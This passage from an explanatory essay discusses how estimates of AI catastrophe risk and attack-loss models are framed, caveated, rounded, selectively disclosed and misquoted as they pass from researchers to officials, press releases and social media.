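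Another version, "Rapid progress raises experts' median risk of AI catastrophe from 2% to 10%," ties the two numbers together, so a campaigner cannot easily quote only the higher one or a company only the lower. But it suggests that governments could cut the risk from 10% to 2% by slowing AI down. The experts were judging worlds in which progress happens to be slow or rapid. The panel's two medians do not measure the other effects that a government-imposed slowdown might have, such as moving development to countries with weaker rules.

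### Length, secrecy and false precision

The headline above has 16 words, and the briefing sentence has more than 50. Adding every known weakness would make the briefing unreadable. The toolkit recommends putting the two or three most important caveats first and explaining what each means for the decision. For example, instead of writing only "The model covers nine kinds of attack," a briefing could say "Do not use this total as the whole national risk, because the model covers only nine kinds of attack." A grade for the strength of the evidence adds only a word or two.

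A detailed model that shows officials where attacks usually fail could also show criminals which stage to improve. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure. The public would receive the broad findings, while trusted technical bodies would also see detailed scenarios and parameter values, depending on their security clearance and legal mandate. Some participants thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact values, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

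Jackson and colleagues do not specify how much uncertainty the public tier should include. There is a good case for always including the range, what kind of range it is and the assumption that affects it most, since these rarely help an attacker. Otherwise a developer could use security as a reason to publish only a reassuring central value. Outsiders still could not check the restricted parts, so the arrangement depends on independent evaluators who can. The participants also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it.

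The ends of a range can also be falsely precise. The toolkit suggests rounding 38.7% to 40% when the uncertainty exceeds a percentage point, and by the same reasoning "$1.4m to $73m" should probably become "$1m to $70m". Adding detail to a model may make this worse if the data are poor, because the extra inputs are guesses too. Jackson and colleagues see more promise in comparing several simpler models. If two models give different annual losses but both rank the same defence first, a government can act on the ranking without settling the size of the loss.

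Rounding doesn't help when the main uncertainty lies outside the range. In that case, the toolkit advises against presenting the range as a final result. When analysts can quantify very little, it suggests that giving no numbers may be better. Applied strictly, this advice would keep most estimates of extinction risk out of government briefings, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want. But ministers will see the figures in the news anyway. A briefing could state that the figures don't come from an established method, then report them as a record of what experts believe.

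### After someone else quotes the estimate

Researchers often have no control over an estimate once they publish it. The toolkit sorts the people who receive an analysis by how much the analyst trusts them to pass it on faithfully and how easily the analyst can reach them.

| Recipient | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| A trusted policy colleague | Share the full detail and keep the relationship going |
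| A respected academic elsewhere | Talk the result through and check that they understood it |
| A colleague who prefers a message without caveats | Explain why the caveats matter to the decision |
| A stranger on social media | Make the original wording hard to misread, and answer common mistakes later |

For the third kind of recipient, some departments have tried seating analysts beside press officers on publication day, which puts someone who knows the range in the room when a journalist asks for a single number. The toolkit reports no results from these trials.

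The press release deserves particular care because it is often the last text the researchers can edit. The toolkit cites a study of health news by Sumner and colleagues (2014), which found that exaggeration in news stories was strongly correlated with exaggeration in press releases. This correlation doesn't establish how much better releases would improve coverage, because some findings may be likely to be exaggerated by anyone who writes about them.

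Hubinger's post on X belongs in the last row of the table because he could not brief the editors who rewrote it. Researchers who expect wide coverage could publish corrections to likely misreadings alongside the estimate, for example "this is not a forecast by our employer" or "10% is the minimum, not our best guess". AI Impacts did something similar in its *FAQ*, but only after news outlets had shortened its result to a risk of extinction.
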